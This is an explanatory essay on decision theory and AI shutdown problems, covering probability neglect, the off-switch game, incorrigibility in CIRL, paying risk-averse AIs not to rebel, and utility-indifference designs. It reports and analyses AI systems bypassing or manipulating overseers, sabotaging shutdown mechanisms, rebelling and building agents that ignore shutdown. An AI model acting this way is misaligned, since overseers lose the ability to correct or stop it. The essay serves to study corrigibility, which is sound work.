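Not every mugger needs to claim magical powers. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub tries to get a free pint by appealing to plausible facts about the distant future and the tiny chance that ordinary actions will affect it.

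### Ignoring small chances

In the eighteenth century, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed neglecting very small probabilities when making decisions, as an answer to the St. Petersburg paradox. Kosonen reports that Bradley Monton thinks we should do this, while Nicholas Smith thinks only that it is permissible. An agent that follows this proposal treats its small credences as 0 when it chooses, but it still keeps them and can still learn from evidence.

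Deciding which probabilities are small enough to ignore is hard. The naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because sensible people ignore that risk. Monton suggests one in 2 quadrillion, and allows people to choose different thresholds within reason. With Monton's threshold, Bostrom's Pascal would keep his wallet, but an agent with a credence of one in a trillion would still pay. Any threshold still allows fanatical choices when the probability is just above it.

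The answer also depends on how one describes the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years covers countless ways those years could go, each with a probability below the threshold. An agent that ignored them all would see no value in the offer. Beckstead and Thomas suggest ranking the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extremes at each end, except to break ties. But if the chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives is just below the threshold, it is then no better than a chance just above the threshold of creating one good life.

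Ignoring small chances can also cost an agent money. Kosonen gives an example for a related view, on which people ignore whatever they know to be false, but the example also works for thresholds. Suppose an agent ignores chances below one in a million. It holds a lottery ticket that pays £1,000 if at least five of its seven numbers are right, which has a chance of one in 10,000. If at least five are right, someone will offer to exchange the ticket for one that pays £100 million if all seven are right, which initially has a chance of one in 10 million.

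The first ticket is worth 10p to the agent and the second is worth nothing. But if the agent learns that at least five numbers are right, the chance that all seven are right rises to one in a thousand. The second ticket is then worth £100,000, so the agent will swap. It can foresee this now, when the swap still looks like giving up 10p for nothing. It will therefore pay a penny to prevent the later offer, although it could keep the first ticket for free by refusing to swap. It could resolve now to refuse, but when the offer came it would have to turn down a ticket it valued a hundred times more than its own. In *Probability discounting and money pumps*, Kosonen (2024) considers several ways to avoid such exploitation and concludes that the problem makes ignoring small probabilities less plausible.

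This remedy also brings back the penny bet. Suppose an agent with Buffon's threshold can win a penny, with one chance in 20,000 of losing a £300,000 house. The bet has an expected loss of about £15, but the agent ignores the chance of losing and accepts. If it accepts 20,000 such bets, one after another, it can win at most £200 and has a 63% chance of losing at least once. If it were offered all the bets together, it would take the 63% chance into account and refuse.

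A lower threshold makes this problem less common but leaves the agent open to more muggers. With a threshold of one in 2 quadrillion, an agent that cares only about money would wrongly risk a loss to gain a penny only if the loss was above about £20 trillion. It could still risk the end of humanity for a penny if it thought the chance was just below the threshold.

The same thing can happen when many people each ignore a small chance. In one of Kosonen's cases, someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a moment of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is small enough to ignore, but the bullet will probably hit somebody. In another, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it. If enough of them fire, one will probably succeed. But if each operator ignores the chance that their own system will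 work, none will pay even a penny to fire it, and the asteroid will hit.

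## AI agents that are certain of their goal

An agent can be certain of its goal and unsure about every fact, like the trustee who is certain that only the size of a child's fund matters. Being certain of its goal does not settle which gambles the agent should take. Suppose someone offers three AI agents that have no money yet a choice between $10 for sure and a 1% chance of $2,000. Each agent is certain what it should maximise, but they maximise different things.

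The first agent's utility is the number of dollars it has. The second agent's utility is the same up to $500 and then stops rising. The third has constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, which means that its attitude to a given gamble stays the same however rich it becomes. Its utility for having *w* dollars is

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e⁻ᵅʷ,

where a larger α makes the agent more averse to risk. In the table, α is 0.01.

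| Utility | $10 for sure | 1% chance of $2,000 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 20 | Gamble |
| Linear up to $500 | 10 | 5 | Sure $10 |
| CARA | 0.095 | 0.010 | Sure $10 |

The choices also depend on the agents' credences. If the first agent thinks the chance of winning is only 0.4%, the gamble is worth 8 to it and it should take the $10. If the third agent thinks the chance is 10%, it should gamble. So an agent certain of its goal need not be reckless. But it can no longer listen to people on the grounds that they may understand the goal better than it does, which is one reason to listen to them.

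### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple game to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an act that is worth *U* to the person. Its goal is to do what is best for her, but it may not know *U*. It can act before she has a chance to stop it, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to either allow the act or switch the robot off.

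| The robot | If the human would switch it off | If the human would allow the act |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | *U* | *U* |
| Waits | 0 | *U* |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(*U*) be the probability that the human allows an act worth *U*. The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(*U*)*U*] − max{E[*U*], 0},

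where E stands for the expected value given the robot's credences.

Suppose the robot has credence 0.9 that the act is worth 10 and 0.1 that it is worth −40. Acting at once has an expected value of 9 − 4, or 5. If the human knows what the act is worth and never makes a mistake, she will allow it if it is worth 10 and block it if it is worth −40, so waiting has an expected value of 9. The robot's incentive to wait is therefore 4, the expected gain from avoiding a 10% chance of losing 40.

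More generally, Theorem 1 of the paper shows that if the human never makes a mistake, Δ is never below 0, and it is above 0 whenever the robot gives some credence to the act's being good and some to its being bad. With credence 0.999 that the act is good, the incentive in the example is still 0.04. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to the theorem that free information never lowers expected utility. The human informs the robot as an accurate laboratory test informs someone who is unsure about a mushroom.

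### A robot with no doubt

If the robot is certain of *U*, it no longer has to average over different values, and the formula has two cases:

- If *U* is above 0, Δ = π(*U*)*U* − *U* = −(1 − π(*U*))*U*.
- If *U* is below 0, Δ = π(*U*)*U* − 0 = π(*U*)*U*.

Neither can be above 0. The first is the expected loss from letting the human stop a good act by mistake, and the second is the expected loss from letting her allow a bad one. It follows that waiting is optimal for a robot that is certain of *U* only if the human always chooses correctly (Corollary 1).

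Even then, waiting only ties with the best alternative, just as Hájek's free ticket ties with getting nothing. Under a rule that breaks ties by dominance, the robot would wait. But if there is any chance that the human will stop a good act, waiting no longer ties with the best alternative, so the rule does not apply.

Suppose the act is worth 10 if the robot is right about it and −40 if the robot is wrong, and the human makes the wrong decision about whether to allow it 1% of the time. A robot that is certain it is right expects 10 from acting at once and 9.9 from waiting for her decision, so it bypasses her to gain 0.1. If it is wrong, acting at once gives −40, while waiting gives −0.4 on average, so it risks losing 39.6 to gain 0.1. A robot that sees more than about a 0.25% chance that it is wrong should wait.

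| How often the human is wrong | Gain from bypassing her if the act is good | Loss if it is bad | Doubt above which the robot should wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 36 | 2.7% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 39.6 | 0.25% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 39.96 | 0.025% |
| One time in a million | 0.00001 | almost 40 | 0.000025% |

The certain robot bypasses the human in every row, and would do so even if a bad act were worth −40 billion. The more reliable the human is, the less the robot gains by bypassing them relative to what it would lose if it were wrong.

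Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also work out Δ for a robot whose credences about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² × E[slope of π] − |μ| × Pr(the human overrules the robot).

The slope of π measures how much more likely the human is to allow an act when it is slightly better. The second term is the robot's expected loss if something unrelated to the act's value, such as lightning, overruled it as often as the human does. When σ is 0, only the second term is left, so a robot that is certain of its goal treats the human's decision as unrelated to the act's value.

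A robot is sometimes right to ignore a human. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. Too much doubt also makes a robot less useful, because a robot that has no idea what people want cannot pick out a useful act to propose. In the paper's simulations, robots produced the most value when they were exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. The game assumes that the robot can learn about *U* only from the human's decision. With another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

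The certain robot in this game knows what the act is worth, which requires more than certainty about the goal. A gardening robot might be certain that it should maximise the harvest but not know that a frost is coming. It would then have a reason to let a better-informed human stop it from planting. But if she wanted to stop it because she preferred a lawn, the robot would regard her preference as a mistake and would have no such reason to let her.

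### When the robot's hypotheses leave out the true goal

A robot can also be unsure of its goal and still be certain that the human is wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with a game in the same framework, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a robot tries to maximise a reward that only the human knows. One action is safe and worth 1, and the other is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot thinks the second action is worth either 2 or 54.

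The faulty robot chooses the second action whatever the human recommends, because both 2 and 54 are better than 1. She loses 50 in half of these cases, or 5% of all cases, which lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, she should expect to lose overall. Adding an instruction to shut down makes no difference, because the faulty robot ignores it. The robot believes that she occasionally gives a wrong instruction by accident, so it assumes the shutdown order is one of these, like the mushroom eater who blames a mix-up at the laboratory.

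Carey explains that Theorem 1 does not help here because it assumes the robot's credences about the reward are right. The faulty robot is unsure whether the action is worth 2 or 54, but it gives the true reward function a credence of 0.

Suppose instead that the robot had started with a little doubt, a credence of only 1% that the sign was wrong, and thought that the human orders a shutdown by accident one time in 200. If the sign is wrong, she has a good reason to order a shutdown half the time, so the order is about 100 times more likely than if the sign is right. After one order, the robot's credence that the sign is wrong rises to about a half. The action's expected value falls to about −11, so the robot should shut down.

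But the programmer would have had to include that hypothesis, and a real robot could have many other faults. Carey argues that reasoning about every possible world and goal is computationally intractable, so designers will have to use approximations, any of which might leave out the truth. He would prefer a shutdown mechanism that works as long as one small, verified part of the system is correct. In his game, programming the robot to obey every shutdown order raises the expected value to 0.9. The human tells the robot to take the safe action and shuts it down if it starts the other one. However, the faulty robot will avoid the situation in which the order takes effect if it can.

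### Single estimates and forced choices

An agent can also act as if it were certain of its goal because it uses only a single estimate of what people want. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study a version of the off-switch game in which the robot learns the human's utilities from her choices. They prove that the robot always remains under the human's supervision if she is fully rational. If her rationality is limited, the robot remains under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utilities. Standard neural networks do not meet this condition because they output a single prediction for each act.

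The earlier numbers show why. A robot with credence 0.9 that an act is worth 10 and 0.1 that it is worth −40 might store only the average, 5. If the human is wrong 1% of the time, acting at once then seems to be worth 5 and waiting only 4.95, because the average doesn't show that the act could be bad. With the full credences, waiting is worth 8.87, because the human would almost always stop the act if it were bad.

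Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Benavoli and colleagues point out that people sometimes cannot compare the two, for instance when each is good in a different way. Someone who has to choose anyway may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. The robot will then see her as less rational than she is, which weakens its incentive to defer to her. In the table above, if the robot thinks she is wrong 10% of the time instead of 1%, it will bypass her even when it has about ten times as much doubt. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want robots to allow for incomplete preferences, where a person neither prefers one option nor finds the two equally good.

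### Putting shutdown first

Benavoli and colleagues also propose a way to make an agent shut down when told to, without trying to cause or prevent that instruction, and otherwise do its work well. They make the agent's preference depend on the instruction, so that it prefers to shut down if the human tells it to and to carry on if she tells it to carry on.

Any finite bonus for obeying could still be too small if the task were valuable enough. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a lexicographic list of utilities, like the list used for back-up credences. The agent compares its options by obedience first and uses the value of the task only to break ties.

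Ranking obedience above useful work solves the problem when it is clear which options are obedient. I think the ranking is too strong under uncertainty. If the agent compares options by their chance of disobedience, it would have to give up any amount of useful work to lower that chance by one in a trillion, which is a form of fanaticism. The ranking is too weak for an agent that is certain an instruction is fake, because however highly the agent ranks obedience, it sees no chance that ignoring the instruction would be disobedient.

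Some existing models do not reliably prioritize allowing shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and others, who warned language models that starting the next task would lead to a shutdown. Some models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over the user's instructions.

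### Paying an agent that has the wrong goal

Forethought's report *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) deals with AIs that may already have a wrong goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. It recommends training AIs to be averse to risk in money and other resources, so that people could pay them not to rebel. This could work even if the AI were certain of its goal.

Suppose an AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe's resources and otherwise leaves it with nothing. If its utility is linear in resources, even a payment it fully trusts would have to be more than half the universe. If it has CARA utility with α at 0.01, its utility can never be above 1, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5. Suppose it has only a 51% credence that people will keep a promise to pay it *x* dollars. Cooperating is then worth

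0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)),

which is above 0.5 when *x* is $394. If the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year, that comes to about 10 cents a day. With α 10,000 times smaller, the price is about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which Forethought thinks could still be worthwhile for a very capable AI.

The report favours constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) because an AI with CARA preferences does not take bigger risks as it gets richer. Trainers can also check its choices without knowing how much wealth it thinks it has.

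The price depends mainly on how the AI's credence in a successful rebellion compares with its credence in being paid. The table below uses the same formula, with α = 0.01 and a 99% credence in being paid.

| Credence that rebellion would succeed | Payment needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | $70 |
| 90% | $240 |
| 98% | $460 |
| 99% or more | No payment is enough |

An AI that is certain it would win will rebel unless it is equally certain of being paid. Even then, no finite payment is quite enough if it expects unlimited winnings. Forethought accepts that paying AIs not to rebel may fail with extremely powerful ones. It hopes people could first make deals with weaker AIs, which would be less sure of winning and could help align their successors.

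### Too much aversion to risk

An AI can also be too averse to risk. Forethought gives the example of an AI that can either cooperate, with a 51% chance of earning $394, or try to steal $10, with a 99% chance of getting away with it. The AI cooperates if α, its level of risk aversion, is 0.01. If α is 0.1, it steals, because $10 would give it 63% of its maximum possible utility.

CARA utility has an upper limit but no lower one, so a small chance of a large enough loss can outweigh any gain. In one of the report's examples, an AI wants blue paperclips and hates red ones. It would turn down a near-certain chance of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. An AI with similar attitudes to human welfare might disobey instructions that slightly raised the risk of a terrible future, or even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse. Forethought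 therefore advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal of simply maximising welfare.

Payments would often make such an AI obey anyway, because it could spend the money on making a catastrophe less bad. According to Forethought, an AI that is 90% confident it could still collect and spend its pay in a catastrophe would follow instructions that made the catastrophe up to about ten times as likely. It would accept a thousandfold increase only if it were more than 99.9% confident.

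Being certain of a fact removes even this extreme caution. An agent with an α of 0.01 and no savings would refuse to risk a debt of $2,000 to win a penny, even if it thought the chance of losing was one in a trillion. But if its credence in winning were exactly 1, it should accept.

### How language models choose

Forethought's proposal would be easier to carry out if language models were already averse to risk, but measurements from 2026 are mixed. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared the risky choices of 20 models with those of human subjects and of an ideal agent that maximises its expected payoff. Models trained to reason came close to the ideal agent, and the order of the options and their framing as gains or losses had little effect on them. Conversational models were less consistent, slightly more like people, and sensitive to both order and framing.

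Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investment portfolios by answering with a single letter, without reasoning first. One portfolio might have an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and the other a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. All twelve models were risk-averse, to different degrees, and preferred a portfolio with a higher return and less risk.

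The models' preferences were less stable in other ways. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one of the original two often changed how strongly a model preferred one of them over the other. Stability scores, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B. The two studies are consistent, because the models closest to maximising expected payoff in the first were reasoning models. If that pattern holds when the stakes are high, reasoning models would be the most expensive to pay.

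A single utility function may not describe a language model's preferences. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that a system that picks the most likely next words will sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The argument assumes that the model's probabilities for words reflect what the words mean, and it applies mainly to choices the model makes in separate conversations. Buchanan and Foster found such cycles, but they were rare. Four of the twelve models scored perfectly for consistency, and the lowest score was 0.857, for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

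The greater difficulty for Forethought's proposal is that developers can train a model only on small gambles, while rebelling would be an enormous one. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100 and then tested it on astronomically large ones. Before training, it chose the safe option, which stood for cooperating with humans, in about 2% of cases. Training on examples of risk-averse answers raised this to about 70%, training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52%, and adjusting the model's internal activity raised it to 39%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effect is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable safeguard.

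Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead gave models a written description of a risk-averse character and trained them to act like that character without the description. They used two Qwen and two Gemma models, and left questions in the format of the test out of the training. In one test question, the model has $70,000 and must choose between two gambles:

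- an 86% chance of winning $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing everything
- a 78% chance of winning $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing everything

The second has an expected gain about $665,000 larger than the first, but a CARA agent with α = 0.01 chooses the first because it has a smaller chance of ruin.

On questions like this, the new method did about as well as training on the test format. When Dhoot and colleagues changed the format, for example by hiding the decision inside a larger piece of work, the best Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the same models trained by the older methods. The new method had no such advantage with the Gemma models. It worked better to describe what kind of agent the model was than to give it rules to follow, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

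The training also had side effects. All four models became more inclined toward immediate rewards. The larger Gemma model became too cautious on every test gamble close to the point where a CARA agent would be indifferent.

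## AI agents built to act as if an event had probability zero

In the off-switch game, a robot that is certain of its goal has a reason to bypass a person who might switch it off by mistake. One proposed remedy is to make the agent act as if nobody will ever use the switch, without changing its goal, so that it has no reason to prevent a shutdown.

### Why designers wanted this

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines that people surround an AI with explosives and keep someone's finger on the detonator, ready to destroy the AI if it turns against them. This would not make a very intelligent AI safe, because it could first take control of the detonator or the person holding it. But if the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as rebelling successfully, seizing the detonator would only complicate its plans. If it did rebel, it would probably leave the detonator alone, so the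 person could still press it.

It is hard to set the utility of shutting down by hand. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies an agent that pursues its normal goal unless someone presses a button, which switches it to the goal of shutting down. Suppose the agent expects 10 units of utility from its normal work and thinks there is a 20% chance that someone will press the button. If shutting down is worth 4, its expected utility is 8.8, and it would give up as much as 1.2 to disable the button. If shutting down is worth 15, it would rather press the button itself. If it could not reach the button, it might do something harmful to make people press it.

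A value of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only while the agent's prospects stay the same. If a windfall raises the value of its normal work to 50, the agent has a reason to protect itself again.

### The compensating term

Utility indifference solves this by adjusting the value of a shutdown to the agent's prospects. Let *U*ₙ be the agent's utility under its normal goal and *U*ₛ its utility under its shutdown goal. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets *U*ₙ. If someone does, it gets *U*ₛ plus a compensating term:

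E[*U*ₙ | no press] − E[*U*ₛ | press].

The first part gives the agent the value it would have expected if no one had pressed the button, and the second subtracts the value it expects from shutting down. Both depend on what the agent does before it finds out whether anyone will press the button.

Suppose that after some action the chance of a press is *p*. If nobody presses, the agent's expected utility is E[*U*ₙ | no press]. If someone does, it is

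E[*U*ₛ | press] + E[*U*ₙ | no press] − E[*U*ₛ | press] = E[*U*ₙ | no press].

The two cases are worth the same, so the overall expected utility is

(1 − *p*) × E[*U*ₙ | no press] + *p* × E[*U*ₙ | no press] = E[*U*ₙ | no press].

The result no longer depends on the probability *p*. When the agent chooses its first action, it behaves like an agent that cares only about *U*ₙ and has credence 0 that the button will be pressed. In the example where shutting down is worth 4, the compensating term is 6, so the agent gets 10 whether or not the button is pressed and will not give up any utility to influence it.

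The agent still obeys when the button is pressed. By then it can no longer change the compensating term, so it can increase its utility only by doing what *U*ₛ favours, which is to shut down.

However, the agent will not give up any utility to make sure that it can shut down properly. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose one version of the software adds 0.01 to utility under the normal goal, but would keep the machines running after a shutdown order, which subtracts 1,000 under the shutdown goal. This version raises the compensating term by 1,000.01, so the agent gains 0.01 even if someone presses the button. It therefore chooses this version.

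This is the penny bet again, and the agent would accept it however large the loss under its shutdown goal was.

### A ticket that cannot lose

Benja Fallenstein, one of Soares's co-authors, uses a lottery to show a stranger consequence of utility indifference. Suppose a ticket costs 1 unit and has a one-in-ten-million chance of winning a million. Its expected winnings are 0.1, so buying it loses 0.9 on average. An agent with utility indifference will refuse the ticket if the lottery is unrelated to its button.

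But suppose the agent can build a device that presses the button whenever the ticket loses. The button then goes unpressed only if the ticket wins, so E[*U*ₙ | no press] is 999,999. The agent buys the ticket and builds the device, and would do so at any ticket price below a million. The ticket will almost certainly lose, and the agent will then shut down with a compensating term that makes up for the prize it didn't win.

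The agent does not need access to its own button. Soares and colleagues point out that it could commit to doing damage whenever it has bad luck, so that people would press the button. It would also have a reason to change people's behaviour if they tended to shut it down after what it considered good news.

The trouble arises because the agent treats "nobody presses the button" as evidence when it chooses its actions. If you learned that the device had not pressed the button, you would have excellent evidence that the ticket had won. But if someone had jammed the button in advance, you would learn nothing about the ticket from its staying up, and the ticket would still have a one-in-ten-million chance of winning. Soares and colleagues suggest that the problem might be solved if the agent instead considered what would happen if something outside its control blocked the press.

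### A change of goal that can fail

Armstrong's original proposal works more like the second kind. In one version, the signal from the button travels along a wire and has a tiny chance of failing, say one in a billion, for reasons the agent cannot influence. If the signal fails, the agent keeps its normal goal. If it gets through, the agent takes on the shutdown goal and receives a different compensating term:

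E[*U*ₙ | press, signal fails] − E[*U*ₛ | press, signal gets through].

A press is now worth E[*U*ₙ | press, signal fails], by the same cancellation as before. The agent now compares a successful shutdown with cases in which someone pressed the button and nothing happened, instead of cases in which nobody pressed it.

This removes the incentive to buy the ticket. If the ticket loses, the device presses the button, and the agent values this as if the signal had failed and left it with a losing ticket. That is worth −1. The plan's expected utility is therefore

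0.0000001 × 999,999 − 0.9999999 × 1 = −0.9,

which is what the ticket is really worth.

The agent must not be able to influence whether the signal fails. Otherwise, it could make sure that someone pressed the button and arrange for the signal to fail only if the ticket won, which would again make the ticket look like a sure win. Armstrong recommends using a quantum measurement as the chance event because its probability should stay fixed. This should also prevent the agent from working out that the signal cannot fail. If it did, it would have to calculate its expected utility given an event with probability 0, which would mean dividing zero by zero.

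Although this agent refuses the ticket, it makes other terrible bets. A commenter on *Double indifference is better indifference*, a later post by Armstrong, remarks that such an agent will accept bets "at any odds" against its goal ever changing. For example, it could arrange for someone to press its button and then bet everything it owns that the signal will fail. An investor who thinks the chance of failure is one in a billion would take the other side, even at ten to one. The agent values a press only by what happens when the signal fails, so it treats the bet as a guaranteed profit and would stake everything even to win a penny.

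The agent can have accurate beliefs about the signal. It can agree with the investor that the chance of failure is one in a billion and that it will almost certainly lose the money. The compensating term stops this loss from affecting its choice.

The post itself addresses a different weakness. The compensation depends on the agent's own expectations, so before a change of goal, the agent could gain by altering how it makes estimates so that it overrated its old goal and underrated its new one. Armstrong adds a second layer of compensation that cancels any such gain. He also proves that this layer is unnecessary if the agent, using each way of making estimates, expects the next one to be right on average. But the agent makes the bets even when it knows the true odds, so accurate estimates don't prevent them.

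### Acting on a belief without holding it

Armstrong (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, explains how an agent can act as if an event were impossible while giving it an accurate credence. Someone who bets any amount on tails, at any odds, may be certain that the coin will not land heads, or may think heads is likely but not care what they lose in that case.

To build such an agent, designers choose an event *X* whose probability the agent cannot influence, and give the agent the same fixed utility *k* in every case where *X* happens. Its expected utility is then

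P(*X*) × *k* + (1 − P(*X*)) × E[*U* | not *X*].

No action can change P(*X*) or *k*, so the agent maximises E[*U* | not *X*], just as it would if it were certain that *X* would not happen. Expected utility is calculated by multiplying credences by utilities, so setting the credence in *X* to 0 has the same effect on choice as giving every outcome in which *X* happens the same utility. This is another reason not to infer an agent's credences from its bets.

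Armstrong's "false thermodynamic miracles" apply the same idea. Suppose people try to switch on a second AI by sending a 100-digit binary code through a noisy gas. The code will almost certainly get through, but there is a minute chance of a "miracle", in which the random motion of the molecules replaces it with 100 random digits. The designers give the first AI a constant utility in every case without a miracle, so it plans only for cases with one. In those cases, the random digits have a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of matching the code, or about one in 10³⁰. The first AI therefore acts as if the second AI will almost certainly stay off, although it fully expects the second AI to turn on.

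When the code arrives, the first AI is not surprised. It had predicted that it would probably have to change its plans, but the only such cases it cared about were the very unlikely ones in which random noise produced exactly the same code. Those are the only cases it still cares about, so it now plans for a world in which the second AI is on.

The agent that denies Kennedy's assassination has to look for a hoax or a miracle to explain what it sees. Armstrong's agent never has to do this, because its beliefs about the world are accurate, but it will bet like someone with absurd beliefs. Before the code arrives, it would risk about £10²⁸ to win a penny on a bet that the second AI will stay off. It would stake any amount on a bet that the miracle has happened.

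### Taylor's three-sided die

The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a related design in 2016 that prepares the agent for both outcomes. Someone secretly rolls a die with three sides of very unequal probability:

- With a tiny probability, a hidden mechanism stops the button from going down.
- With the same tiny probability, a hidden mechanism pushes the button down.
- Otherwise, neither mechanism operates, and people control the button as usual.

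The agent sees the button but not the die. Its utility counts only the two rare cases, with a weight of *q* on its normal goal in the first and 1 − *q* on its shutdown goal in the second. In both cases, nothing the agent does to people or the button can affect whether the button goes down, so it has no reason to interfere. If it sees the button go down, it can rule out the first case and will pursue its shutdown goal. Until then it prepares for both outcomes, so it has reason to make sure its machines can shut down.

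The agent's preparations can be badly out of proportion to what is likely, as Armstrong notes about designs of this kind. If the two weights are equal and people plainly intend to press the button, the agent will still devote half its effort to preparing for the case in which they try and fail.

Taylor calls the first problem with the design "bad bets". In the cases that count, the position of the button has nothing to do with what people want, so the agent bets as if there were no connection. Suppose it cares about money under both goals, and someone offers a bet that gains *g* if the button stays up and loses *L* if it goes down. The agent accepts if

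*q*/(1 − *q*) > *L*/*g*.

This is the inequality for the penny bet, with *q* in place of the agent's credence. If *q* is a half, the agent will risk 2 to win 3 even after people have announced that they are about to press the button. As *q* approaches 1, the design becomes a version of utility indifference, and the limit on the possible loss disappears.

| Design | Ticket, with a device that presses the button if it loses | Bets against a press or a change of goal |
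|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Buys it as a sure win | Accepts at any odds |
| Armstrong's variant | Refuses, at −0.9 | Accepts at any odds once it expects a press |
| Taylor's die | Refuses, at −0.9 | Accepts at odds up to *q*/(1 − *q*) |

Taylor's second problem is that an agent planning for the button to fail may try to stop people from controlling it in other ways.

### What later analyses found

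In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) assess whether these designs keep people in control. Their standard requires that the agent shut down when told to, that it ensure people ask for a shutdown whenever they would be better off with one, and that shutting it down not leave people worse off than some neutral level. Utility indifference meets a weak version of this standard, and only under strong assumptions. Because the agent in effect assumes that nobody will order a shutdown, it may create other agents that do not shut down. Taylor's approach, which Carey and Everitt call causal indifference, is better in this respect.

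Neither design gives the agent a reason to keep people properly informed. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, a person wants the agent to shut down half the time, and will say so unless the agent manipulates them. Manipulating them serves the agent's normal goal. Under both designs, the agent is indifferent to whether this changes the person's instruction, so it manipulates them and then obeys whatever they say. The person's expected utility is −0.25, whereas a shutdown would have given them 0.

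Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that makes their three conditions into strict constraints. The third would rule out some bad bets, such as an agent staking its owner's savings that it won't be shut down, because a shutdown would then ruin the owner. But to apply the constraints directly, the agent would need to know what is good and bad for people. Designers who could specify that might simply build an agent to maximise it, and indifference was attractive because it worked without such knowledge.

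More recent work has extended the idea from a button to how long an agent runs. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to prefer one outcome to another only if they run for equally long in both. With some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility but ignores how likely it is to run for each length of time. Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describe the intended result as an agent that never gives anything up to make one length more likely than another.

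Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (June 2026) compares these agents to someone who reasons that they shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they will be richer if they don't pay. That person ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely. Likewise, an agent that is neutral about how long it runs ignores how its actions affect that.

Thorstad's example is a two-step game in which an agent collects coins and can press a button to add three more steps. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects more coins. A neutral agent chooses at random between the short game and the long one, however many coins the long game offers. Thorstad considers this a large sacrifice for safety, and doubts that the evidence of models resisting shutdown is strong enough to justify it. In one experiment, three leading models stopped resisting when researchers explained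 exactly how to allow the shutdown.

Thorstad objects that neutrality reduces performance, but it also seems to allow bad bets. If an agent ignores how likely it is to run for a short time, that probability cannot affect its decision to bet on running for a long time.

### Can the bad bets be removed?

Neither Carey and Everitt nor Thorstad offers a practical way to remove the bad bets and keep the benefits of indifference. Requiring the agent to bet sensibly can conflict with safety. A discussion of *an impossibility proof relevant to the shutdown problem* describes an AI with two plans, both of which leave almost no chance that anyone will press the shutdown button. In one plan, nobody is likely to press it because the AI has changed people's values so that they no longer object to what it is doing. That plan achieves more of the AI's normal goal, so a condition meant to ensure sane bets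 would make the AI prefer it. According to the discussion, a solution needs to consider something like what people would have done if the AI had not changed them.

Armstrong's "policy counterfactual" is a method of this kind. The agent adopts the goal that people would have chosen for it if it had followed some default policy, such as doing nothing. It now weighs every case by its true probability, under one goal or the other, so the design no longer hides losses from it. But people can no longer control the agent with the real button, because it follows the choice they would have made under the default policy.

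It may be impossible for an agent to have a working button, price bets correctly and be completely indifferent to whether the button is pressed. Suppose an agent prices bets correctly and sees a 1% chance of a press. It accepts a bet that gains 1 if nobody presses the button and loses 50 if someone does, because the expected gain is 0.49. The agent will now be 51 worse off if someone presses the button than if nobody does, which gives it a reason to stop them. Utility indifference removes that reason by compensating the agent for the loss, but with the same compensation the agent would accept the bet even if the chance of a press were 99%.

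Designers could forbid the agent to bet on its own shutdown button. That would stop the deal with the investor, but any plan that does slightly better if the agent keeps running and much worse if it shuts down amounts to the same kind of bet, even if no one takes the other side. The choice of software for the building site is an example.
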